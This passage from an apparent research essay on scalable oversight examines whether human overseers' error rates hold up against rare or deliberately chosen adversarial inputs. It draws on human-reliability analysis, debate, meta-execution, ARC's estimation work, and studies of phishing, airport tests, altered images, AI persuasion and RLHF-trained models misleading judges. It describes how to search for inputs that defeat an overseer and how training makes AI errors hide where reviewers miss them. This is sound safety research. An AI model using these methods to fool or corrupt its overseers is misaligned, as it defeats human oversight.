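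These success rates are far worse than an ε of 1 in 100 would imply, but the overseers were AI models instead of people, and their opponents were trying to beat them. The games are also simplified. In Backdoor Code, for example, more capable models succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect. Engels and colleagues prompted the models to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might behave differently. They also acknowledge that multiplying across steps ignores dependence between the steps.

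Engels and colleagues suggest a "control half-life" for systems that rely on repeated oversight, defined as the time until a permanent loss of control becomes as likely as not. If each attempt at oversight has a 1 percent chance of failing, the half-life is 69 attempts, the same as the number of consultations in the table above. An HRA estimate depends on the task and the working conditions, so it would stay the same if a far more capable system wrote the subanswers. In their model, by contrast, the overseer's chance of success generally falls as the system being overseen becomes more capable.

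## Why an average error rate does not cover the worst inputs

The estimate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 for a careful consultation assumed that the question contained no trap. A trap that makes an overseer fail every time can be so rare that it has almost no effect on her average error rate. It will probably do no harm if questions reach her at random, but it can do a lot of harm if someone looks for it.

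### Splitting the average in two

Let δ be the share of questions that are adversarial inputs (bad inputs, for short), q the failure rate on those questions, and ε₀ the failure rate on all the others. The average is then

ε = (1 − δ)ε₀ + δq

Suppose ε₀ is 1 in 1,000, one question in a billion is a bad input, and the overseer always fails on it. Then ε is 0.001000001 instead of 0.001, an increase of one part in a million.

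No experiment could detect that increase. Even researchers who knew ε₀ exactly would need about 10¹⁵ consultations before the random variation in their result was as small as the effect. At fifteen minutes each, that is 125 billion years of work for one person.

### Meeting a bad input by chance

If questions arrive at random, a tree of N consultations meets Nδ bad inputs on average. The table uses the same numbers as before.

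| Consultations | Expected ordinary failures | Expected bad inputs | Chance of at least one bad input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

In a tree of a million consultations, only ordinary failures are worth worrying about. But if each overseer asks ten subquestions, a tree with ten levels below the root contains more than ten billion consultations, and a few of them will almost certainly involve bad inputs.

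Ten bad inputs add almost nothing to a count of ten million ordinary failures, but each may do far more harm than an ordinary failure. Every copy of the overseer that reviews the answer fails on the same input, so the usual checks don't work, and a corrupted overseer may pass the input on to others.

### Meeting one because someone looked for it

If an opponent knows a bad input and can get an overseer to read it, the overseer fails with probability q, regardless of δ. A small δ only makes such an input harder to find, and how much harder depends on the search method. Finding one by trying random questions on a real person would take about a billion attempts, or 125,000 years of her working time. With a machine imitation of her that answered 10,000 questions a second, the same search would take about 28 hours. An opponent who already knew what sort of question confuses people could skip most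 of the search.

A successful attack might not show up in the average error rate, ε. One planted question in a tree of a million raises ε only from 0.001 to 0.001001.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this problem in debate. In that method of oversight, one AI system argues for a claim, another argues against it, and people answer the small questions on which the argument depends. A low human error rate on normal questions doesn't make the debate safe, because trained debaters may learn to ask very unusual questions, most of which people get wrong.

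If no question is more than c times as common in use as in testing, the error rate in use is at most c times the measured rate. For example, if the measured rate is 0.001 and c is 10, the error rate in use is at most 0.01. But an opponent can take a question that came up one time in a billion in testing and make it certain to appear. Then c is a billion, and the limit is above 1, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

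As a partial remedy, UK AISI proposes letting the system that argues against the claim overrule the human answers to a fraction ε of questions of its choice. The system arguing for the claim can then win only with an argument that holds even if people are wrong about all of those questions. The designers still have to choose the set of questions over which to measure ε. They can observe what the systems ask, but they may not know what people would normally be asked.

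A commenter on the post also points out that the questions relevant to one problem may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. In the bridge example, the questions an overseer could ask about one bridge make up far less than a thousandth of all questions. An opponent allowed to overrule a thousandth of all answers could therefore overrule every answer about that bridge and defeat any argument about it.

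The same commenter asks how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in reply is to compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams who have more time. Another is to raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it slightly. That would set ε by what keeps the method useful, which may be less strict than safety requires.

Training can also search for bad inputs without anyone intending it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an AI gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and a reviewer catches 95 percent of those errors. If training removes every kind of error she catches, the AI will be wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, but she will miss all the errors that remain. Her error rate on the original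 answers would not predict this.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose testers put n questions to an overseer and she fails none of them. If her true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, her failure rate is below about 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three.

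| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million consultations | Work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 1.25 years |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 | 125 years |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 3,750 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 375,000 years |

An overseer with an ε₀ of 1 in 1,000 would make about ten ordinary errors in 10,000 trials, so her record wouldn't be clean. Testers can still apply the rule to input-triggered failures alone if they can tell them apart from ordinary errors. The rule also requires test questions from the same mix as the questions she will face later.

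Software engineers have faced the same limits. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours in civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is reasonable, but it is difficult to show that a system meets it.

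They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, testers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

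An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of a program can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from that opinion. In one example, testers have only a thousand hours to check that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, so they essentially have to believe the claim before they start.

A good record for the method of building a system doesn't add much assurance either. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92 percent after ten successes. Similar reasoning applies to trusting a new overseer because the last ten chosen the same way did well.

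Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the program averaged 289 units of running time between failures after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 after 74,364 units. With almost twelve times as much testing, the program ran less than four times as long between failures. Common faults appear first, while rare ones remain undetected. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Practice and feedback would presumably also correct an overseer's common mistakes first.

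When engineers can't run enough tests, they often test under harsher conditions. A beam that holds twice its expected load will probably hold the expected load for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software, which fails on particular combinations of events and not because some identifiable stress is too high. Fatigue and time pressure do make many ordinary human errors more common, but a failure triggered by a particular input is more like a software failure, because a rested overseer with plenty of time may fail on that input just as surely as a tired one.

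Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Requirements had since become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier plant. They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate, explaining that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

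By then, faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but a longer test is useful only if the marking is reliable enough. Similarly, a trained imitation of an overseer could easily answer a billion questions, but someone would still have to recognise the bad answers.

### Opponents who choose their moment

Terrorism experts have argued about whether a probabilistic risk assessment should treat an attack as one more event with a probability. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concluded that probabilistic event trees alone are not enough to model terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent opponents who make decisions to achieve their aims. Ezell and colleagues challenged this conclusion because they thought intelligence analysts could account for what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack.

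In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) object that attackers gather information and research their options before deciding what to do. A pump failure, by contrast, isn't planned for the worst time. In a reply to Ezell and colleagues, Brown and Cox (2011) add that probabilistic risk estimates may be worse than useless when attackers know things that the analysts don't.

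Suppose one of 10,000 suspicious questions is a bad input, but the analyst can't tell which. She might reasonably give an attacker who sends one of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the bad one. But if the attacker has already tried all 10,000 on an imitation of the overseer and found the bad one, the chance is 1. The analyst's figure correctly reflects her uncertainty about which question is bad, but it doesn't predict which one the attacker will send.

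Attackers can also respond to the defence. Suppose an overseer has two weaknesses, analysts expect attackers to use the first 80 percent of the time, and there is time to train her against only one. If attackers didn't change their behaviour, training her against the first would remove 80 percent of the risk. But an attacker who learns about the training will use the second every time, and the risk won't fall at all.

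The alternative is to model the attacker's choice as a decision, as game theory does. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) compares the two approaches on the same illustrative problem. Ezell and colleagues reasonably argue that someone dividing a budget needs some estimate of how likely each kind of attack is. But that likelihood depends on the attacker's aims and knowledge, which can't be learned from a count of an overseer's past errors.

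### Where deliberate harm falls in THERP

The handbook excludes malevolent behaviour, but only deliberate actions calculated to cause harm. Swain and Guttmann still count deliberate rule-breaking as an error if the person means well. One example is an operator who loosens a reactor's shutdown limits because managers have harshly punished staff for unnecessary shutdowns.

The exclusion concerns harm by the workers themselves. An honest operator deceived by an outsider still makes an error by the handbook's definition, because her action falls outside the limits the system sets. But the handbook has no error rate for her, since its tables cover tasks such as reading meters and restoring valves. Swain and Guttmann say they did not study plant security.

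The handbook covers some inputs that make nearly everyone fail. Swain and Guttmann describe "populational stereotypes", or shared expectations about how things work. Americans expect a tap marked C to run cold, but in Mexico the C stands for *caliente*, or hot. An American visitor who doesn't know this will choose the wrong tap almost every time, however careful he is. Analysts can find problems like this in advance because they know what people expect, but they can't find a trap that depends on a weakness nobody has noticed.

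Their account of rare errors doesn't fit such a trap either. They call an occasional surprising mistake by a skilled person a "sporadic" error and compare it to a marksman's wild shot. Their remedy is to collect many such mistakes from many people and look for the conditions that cause them. But an overseer who reads the same bad input again will probably fail again, unlike the marksman, who will probably hit the target on his next shot. The remedy also can't work for an input that has never come up, because there are no mistakes to collect.

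### Making bad inputs harder to find

Christiano separates two goals that an average error rate combines. Reliability amplification lowers the chance of failure on an input where the overseer usually succeeds. *Security amplification* is meant to make inputs on which the overseer often fails rarer or, more usefully, harder to find.

Christiano prefers to measure how hard bad inputs are to find rather than what share of all inputs they make up, for the reason the 28-hour search illustrates. If finding one takes an impossible amount of work, nobody will meet one in practice. He hopes to multiply the difficulty through repeated rounds of amplification. If an opponent needs a million attempts at first and each round makes the search ten times harder, six rounds raise the number to a trillion. After each round, a new machine-learning system learns to imitate the more secure process, so the resources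 needed to run it don't grow with every round.

In 2016 Christiano suggested *meta-execution*, a method in which no overseer reads the whole input. Suppose a phrase of three ordinary words makes an overseer fail. Under meta-execution, a separate copy of the overseer reads each word and answers questions about it. Another copy works out how the words fit together without seeing them. The system can then respond to the sentence even though no overseer has read the whole phrase.

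An opponent could still try to make one of the copies write the phrase while discussing the input. The copies can make this harder by choosing their wording partly at random. If the phrase then appears in only 1 percent of attempts, q on that input falls from 1 to 0.01. The input-triggered failure would then be something like an ordinary error, which voting can handle. A majority vote among three independent attempts would reduce the failure probability further, to about 0.0003.

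Splitting up the words doesn't help against an argument that is convincing but wrong, because somebody still has to judge the argument. Christiano suggests judging it in more abstract steps, such as asking whether a conclusion follows from two premises and then checking that procedure for mistakes. But a clever enough argument might look sound at every level of checking. If one exists, attacking the system will never be harder than finding that argument, however many rounds are added. Christiano isn't sure this would count as a failure, since an argument that survives every check may deserve to convince people.

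A third kind of weakness is an intuition that nobody can break into parts. A person may answer a question in twenty seconds but be unable to explain the answer. If a disturbing thought experiment distorts that judgement, the overseers can only check it by approaching the question in other ways and seeing whether the answer changes.

Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work by itself, though he still considered the basic approach plausible. Even a successful version would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, and training could introduce others. Few researchers seem to have pursued the idea since.

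Shortly before publishing the proposal, Christiano had said in a discussion that it would be enough to resist opponents no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. A critic replied that there seem to be only two ways to secure a computer system, proving it secure or finding its weaknesses before the attacker does. The second fails against an attacker even slightly cleverer than the defenders. Christiano thought the only realistic candidate was adversarial training, in which a "red team" looks for inputs that make the system fail so that it can learn to handle them. The critic doubted that a red team could find every kind of weakness that another AI might find.

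### Questions that change the overseer's mind

David Udell describes a more dangerous kind of bad input, the *adversarial question*, which changes an overseer's goals so much that she stops answering in good faith. She may then write misleading answers to influence the overseers above her. In the handbook's terms, the change in her goals is an error with no known rate, and the misleading answers are malevolent behaviour, which the handbook leaves out.

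Udell considers three sources of such questions:

- Political and religious arguments have persuaded many people to abandon their previous goals, so writing can clearly have this effect. Udell thinks that a carefully chosen overseer, warned to be on guard, would resist most of it.
- A threat could be harder to resist. An overseer might use an automatic theorem prover and receive what looks like a valid proof that someone will torture copies of her unless she obeys.
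- Some sequences of characters might affect people in ways nobody has imagined, as flashing lights can cause a seizure.

The last possibility depends on how many messages there are. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 280 characters. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them could corrupt a reader, there would still be more than 10³⁰⁰ such messages, yet nobody choosing messages at random would ever find one. Udell thinks they probably exist, because people didn't evolve to be secure and have explored only a small part of the possible ideas. That is a plausible argument that δ is above zero, but it doesn't show how large δ is.

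Udell thinks several precautions together could solve the problem. Overseers could follow a rulebook that forbids open-ended computer searches and lets them decline dangerous questions. Extra copies could read other copies' work records and remove any that seem corrupted, using roughly twice the resources. The tree could also limit messages to about six common words, a length Christiano has suggested is short enough to be safe.

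With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10¹⁸ possible six-word messages. That is far fewer than 10⁴⁰⁰, but a person reading one every second would still need about 32 billion years to check them all. One reader of Udell's essay also pointed out that a short message only has to make the overseer ask for the next part of the argument.

The rulebook has a different drawback. Udell suggests that overseers might decline all questions about politics, threats and bargaining. The tree then couldn't help with those subjects, even if an opponent forced the people who run it to deal with them.

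### If nobody is searching

Another reader replied to Udell that bad inputs of this kind are almost impossible to eliminate but probably don't matter unless a powerful opponent is looking for them. The numbers above support this for small trees and a very small δ. The reader was more worried about patterns that repair themselves as they spread. For example, if one copy receives a slightly altered version of a popular but mistaken idea and restores the original before passing it on, the idea can spread through the tree without an opponent's help. These patterns would look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human habits. Changes to how the tree works might remove them, and Udell largely accepted the point.

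A third reader asked about opponents outside the tree. Another AI could search for a message that looks harmless to the first overseer who reads it but leads the tree to produce a dangerous question several levels down. A rule against searches inside the tree wouldn't prevent this. Udell answered that the essay assumed no opponent with AI help could reach the tree.

The reassuring reply therefore depends on keeping the tree closed to outside inputs. An overseer who reads web pages, letters from strangers or answers from an untrusted AI receives inputs that someone may have selected to mislead them. Even in a closed tree, training could lead to inputs that the overseer judges wrongly, as in the example of the AI whose remaining errors were all ones its reviewer would miss.

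### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

If a failure never appears in a sample, the sample can only set an upper limit on how often that failure occurs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate the rate of such failures from a model's inner workings instead.

Reading a program might reveal a failure rate too low for testing to measure. Suppose a program fails only when 30 independent conditions are all true, and each is true for half of all inputs. A million test inputs would almost certainly produce no failures, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of only 3 in a million. Someone who could read the program would multiply 30 halves together and get a rate of about 1 in a billion.

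THERP similarly multiplies the error rates of steps to estimate the probability of an accident that nobody has seen. It has the same weakness, because the result can be badly wrong if the conditions are related. For AI models, ARC wants to divide the calculation into simple parts that can't "conspire" to hide a failure.

An ARC researcher describes the plan in a personal account. The developers would watch a model during training, record the structures that form inside it and use them to improve an estimate of how often it will fail catastrophically. They would then train the model until the estimate was low enough. The estimate should be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never relies on unseen behaviour resembling behaviour already seen.

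The researcher illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Some have an even number of prime factors and the rest have an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors. Ordinary sampling would suggest that 52 percent of all the numbers do. A mechanistic estimate assumes that each number is equally likely to fall into either group, independently of the others. The 1,000 results then change only the count for those 1,000 numbers, so the overall estimate stays at almost exactly 50 percent.

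If the assumptions are wrong, ARC argues, there is some structural reason that someone could find and add to the calculation. ARC's main success so far is a method that estimates the average output of simple neural networks more efficiently than sampling does, for typical networks with random weights and random inputs. The researcher says the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of adding structure to an estimate. The group has also spent little time on realistic inputs.

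Even a perfect estimator would need a distribution of expected inputs. The researcher is willing to learn this distribution from samples, reasoning that nature, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimised to fool anyone. That is reasonable for ordinary users' questions but not for questions an attacker picks, so an estimate for ordinary users would have the same limitation as ε. It could still reveal that a rare failure exists, which 10,000 trials without a failure can't do, and developers could repeat the calculation for the questions an attacker might choose.

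The method would be much harder to apply to a person, because it starts from a complete description of the network and nobody has one for a human brain. Even a complete description might not be enough, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading the code learns nothing beyond what the program does. ARC therefore thinks it has to watch the network's structures as they form, which for an overseer would mean recording the changes in her brain since childhood.

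It would be more realistic to study a machine trained to imitate her, because its developers have its weights and can record its training. Christiano expects a competent imitation to behave badly on the same inputs as she does, so studying it might also reveal some of her weaknesses. The developers would still need a precise mathematical rule for which answers count as bad, and Christiano calls this the most neglected part of ARC's programme.

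## Tests in which someone tries to make people fail

People fail more often on inputs chosen to trip them up. In most of the experiments that also measured a comparable control rate, these inputs raised the failure rate by a fifth to two-thirds. Airport testers and designers of altered pictures have come much closer to making people fail every time, but under conditions unlike those of a careful consultation. No study described here shows a short text that reliably makes an expert fail when the expert has been warned and has plenty of time.

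### Phishing emails

A phishing email is disguised as a message from a trusted sender so that the reader will click a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers send harmless imitations to their own staff to see who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses eight months of these tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre.

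The tests used ten different emails. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.82 percent, for an email about an Outlook password, to 30.80 percent, for one about vacation policy. The subject alone doesn't explain this 17-fold difference, because another email about staff benefits got clicks from only 7.62 percent.

The average click rate across all emails was about 12.7 percent. A sender who knew which of the ten emails worked best would get 2.4 times that rate. If people clicked independently, sending that email to ten people would give a 97 percent chance of at least one click. But neither 17 nor 2.4 compares chosen inputs with ordinary ones, because all ten emails were deceptive. Clicking a link in a genuine email isn't an error, so the trial has no ordinary error rate.

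Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once. The figure would have been about 64 percent if everyone had been equally likely to click, so some people were probably warier than others. But only 9.8 percent clicked three times or more, and avoiding one email was a poor predictor of avoiding the next.

Training made little difference. Employees who had just completed their annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. A second kind of training, which appeared on screen whenever someone clicked, lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, while the click rates for the most and least effective emails differed by 29 points. More than half of these on-screen training sessions ended within ten seconds.

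Earlier studies were more favourable to training, but many measured quiz scores or had no untrained comparison group. Larger trials have mostly superseded them. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that on-screen training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes large reviews of the research as inconclusive, with studies reporting lower, unchanged and higher click rates after training.

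It isn't settled whether phishing training works. *Does Phishing Training Work?* reports a randomised trial with about 4,000 employees of a US financial technology firm, in which interactive training raised reporting of suspicious emails by 37 percent. Reporting can protect an organisation even if some people still click. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports exposed new phishing campaigns quickly and with a manageable workload. Copies of one overseer would gain less from reporting because they tend to notice the same things.

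In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a presentation of the San Diego results, Dameff states the main lesson: "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!"

### Weapons at airport checkpoints

US government testers try to carry fake weapons and explosives past airport screeners. According to ABC News, the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) called the agency's own testers "super terrorists" in 2013 because they knew its procedures exactly and could hide things better than real terrorists could.

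The results of undercover tests at US airport checkpoints are official secrets, so the public figures come from leaks. *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015) repeats an ABC News report that undercover agents got through in 67 of 70 tests, or 96 percent. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites an unnamed source who said that checkpoints had failed more than half of a new set of tests. Asked whether the failure rate was 80 percent, the source said that was "in the ballpark".

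These error rates reflect more than screeners' mistakes, since even a perfect screener may miss an item that the scanner doesn't show. Fortune (2017) attributes the later failures to screeners, their equipment or their procedures. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), the inspector general's public summary of those tests, also found weaknesses in both screeners and equipment. Roth (2016), the inspector general's testimony to the Senate, attributes failures to both technology and human error.

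The quality of the tests is also uncertain. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the TSA found problems in its own covert testing process in 2015.

We can't calculate a ratio of chosen-input failures to ordinary failures here, because nobody knows how many weapons ordinary passengers carry through unnoticed. Some of the failures may have little to do with the testers' skill, since players in the smartphone luggage game described earlier missed most of the rarest items even though nobody had used inside knowledge to hide them.

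### Pictures altered to mislead

A small, calculated change to a picture can make a neural network mistake a panda for a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such changes also affect people. The researchers altered pictures to mislead ten networks at once, then showed them to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each. The viewers chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

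Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the altered pictures than on the originals. The changes might have caused this simply by making the pictures less clear, so the researchers also applied them upside down. Most people did worse with the changes the right way up than upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points, in what appears to be the same experiment.

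Veerabadran and colleagues also gave people unlimited time. On cats and dogs, the error rate was 13.5 percent for altered pictures and 8.9 percent for the upside-down control, a ratio of 1.5. They warn that the changes may have hidden useful parts of the picture.

In a test with much smaller changes, people saw two altered versions of a picture and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. They picked the version the network predicted 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, as would happen if the alteration decided 4 percent of the choices and people guessed the rest. A neural network that hadn't helped to design the changes picked the predicted version 85.3 percent of the time.

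*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* casts doubt on the idea that people and networks see such pictures alike. In its experiments, people and networks agreed only weakly, and their agreement fell almost to chance after the researchers controlled for details such as which pictures and answer options people saw.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a far larger effect. The researchers altered pictures of animals using neural networks given extra training to resist such alterations. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest alterations in the main tests, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, people gave it 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent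 by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

In the same experiment, image changes designed with ordinary networks barely affected people, while changes designed with a better model of human vision affected them much more. The weak effects in the older studies therefore don't show that human vision is robust. A failed search for inputs that mislead an overseer could be equally uninformative if the search used a poor model of her.

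It is less clear that 90 percent of these answers were errors. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the original label, but a picture of a dog altered until nearly everyone sees a bird may reasonably count as a picture of a bird. They also corrected for each person's careless answers, which removes much of the ordinary error rate, so the ratio of this rate to the ordinary one would mean little.

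### A program that chooses what people experience

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) ran the test closest to the attack described in the previous section, in which an opponent practises on an imitation of the overseer. They trained a small neural network to imitate people's choices in simple games, trained a second program to steer the network's choices, and then used the second program on real people.

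In the first game, players chose between two squares for 100 rounds and sometimes received a reward. The program had to assign 25 rewards to each square but could decide when. The 157 players chose the program's target square 70 percent of the time. Neither choice was an error, so this experiment has no failure ratio.

The second game did have right and wrong answers. Over 350 trials, players pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. The program could change only the order of the shapes. Players made an average of 11.7 errors when the program chose the order and 9.5 when the order was random. Those are error rates of 3.3 and 2.7 percent, a ratio of 1.2.

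The third was an investment game in which the program decided how much of each investment to pay back. The program earned significantly more than a partner that paid back random amounts. A version trained to make the outcome fair also succeeded, so the same method can help people as well as exploit them.

The quality of the imitation mattered. In simulations of the first game, a program trained against an imitation of human players led that imitation to the target square 76.4 percent of the time. A program trained against a standard learning algorithm did so 58.1 percent of the time. The imitations were very simple, with at most ten units of memory, and the games were simple too. An opponent would need a much more complex imitation to attack someone who is judging an argument.

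### Persuasion by AI

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports far larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that was trying to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. Leading models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group.

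A 200-word written message moved opinions less, by about 7 points. After a month, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also had one model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and a second model choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models but about 0.6 for leading commercial ones. Information about the individual participant added less than half a point on average. Asking the models to focus on facts and evidence worked better, though the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

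Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these results can't give a failure ratio. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions with two possible answers instead. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade them argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

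People chose the wrong answer 45.7 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4 percent of the time when a human did. People who took the quiz alone were wrong about 30 percent of the time. The error rate with Claude was therefore roughly 1.5 times the rate for people working alone, although the figures may not cover exactly the same questions. The quiz takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, apparently because people learned that its advice was unreliable.

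The models in both studies are several generations old. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power increases its persuasive effect by about 1.6 points, so newer models may well have larger effects. Their figures also show that a model's later training can matter more than its size.

### Answers trained to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people approve of. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages and 10 programming students to judge computer programs, and paid them more for correct decisions.

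The table shows how often judges accepted a wrong answer, before and after the model's training. The two reading rows used different approval signals.

| Task | Before training | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, signal from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Reading, signal from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 1.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 1.6 |

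The models barely improved at the tasks. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran slightly more tests, so the judges weren't being lazy. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the resulting model misled people far less often.

These were small models from 2023, and the judges had only three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. The judges might have done considerably better with more time. But the experiment shows that an error rate measured before a model is trained can underestimate how often judges err afterwards.

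### What the ratios can tell us

The next table collects the ratios that have a reasonable control rate.

| Test | Control rate | Chosen-input rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged shapes | 2.7% | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| Altered pictures, unlimited time | 8.9% | 13.5% | 1.5 |
| Quiz, Claude arguing for the wrong answer | About 30% | 45.7% | About 1.5 |
| Approval-trained answers | 29.6–46.7% | 47.9–70.2% | 1.5–1.6 |

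These ratios are much smaller than the thousandfold or millionfold increases that a rare trap could cause, but they can't rule out such increases. If people already fail 40 percent of the time, no input can multiply their failure rate by more than 2.5. An overseer who normally fails once in 100 consultations could fail up to 100 times as often.

Comparing odds avoids this ceiling. Training for approval multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong answer by between 2.2 and 2.7. If the same happened to an overseer with an ε of 1 in 100, her failure rate would rise to between 2 and 3 percent. But there is no particular reason to expect the same multiplier for her, and the experimental results are averages over many chosen inputs, while an opponent would use only the one most likely to make her fail.

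### Many people or one person

A click rate of 31 percent could mean that three people in ten would always click on that email and the rest never would, or that everybody would click on it on three days out of ten. Ho and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, because nearly everyone received each email only once.

The difference matters for a tree of copies, because a vote among the copies helps only in the second case. In the first case, whoever chooses the overseer has a 31 percent chance of choosing someone whose copies all click. In the second, a majority of three independent copies would click 23 percent of the time, and a majority of a larger group would click less often.

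Persuasion results have the same problem. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and nobody else moved. The difference might not matter to an election campaign, but it would matter to an opponent who needs one particular overseer to fail. In the quiz, some people followed Claude's advice, good or bad, on only one question in ten, while others followed it every time.

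To show that an input reliably defeats one careful person, researchers would need to test that person repeatedly. This is difficult because people remember what they have seen. A model trained to imitate the person can start each test without memory of the earlier ones, but those tests measure the model rather than the person.

### A forewarned expert with plenty of time

The tests with the highest failure rates all lack something that a careful overseer would have.

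| Test | Who judged | Warning | Time | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints, 2015 | Trained screeners with scanners | Covert tests were routine | A working checkpoint | 96% |
| Altered pictures | Online volunteers | None needed to name an animal | Under a second | About 90% |
| Approval-trained answers | Experienced readers | Asked to find the correct answer | Three minutes | 70% |
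| Quiz with Claude | Online volunteers | Told the advice might not help | A live chat | 46% |
| Best phishing email | Hospital staff | Knew that tests happened, but not when | A working day | 31% |

The seven Halden crews that all missed a leaking valve were short of time too.

These studies don't show whether a short text can reliably defeat a forewarned, unhurried expert, because none of the researchers searched for one. To test this directly, researchers would need a good imitation of one expert. They would search for short texts that make the imitation fail, then give those texts to the expert, with hours to answer each one. If she failed on none of 300 texts from that search, the rule of three would put her failure rate on similar texts below about 1 percent. A search with a better imitation could still find a text that works, just as searches with better networks found pictures that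 changed what people saw.
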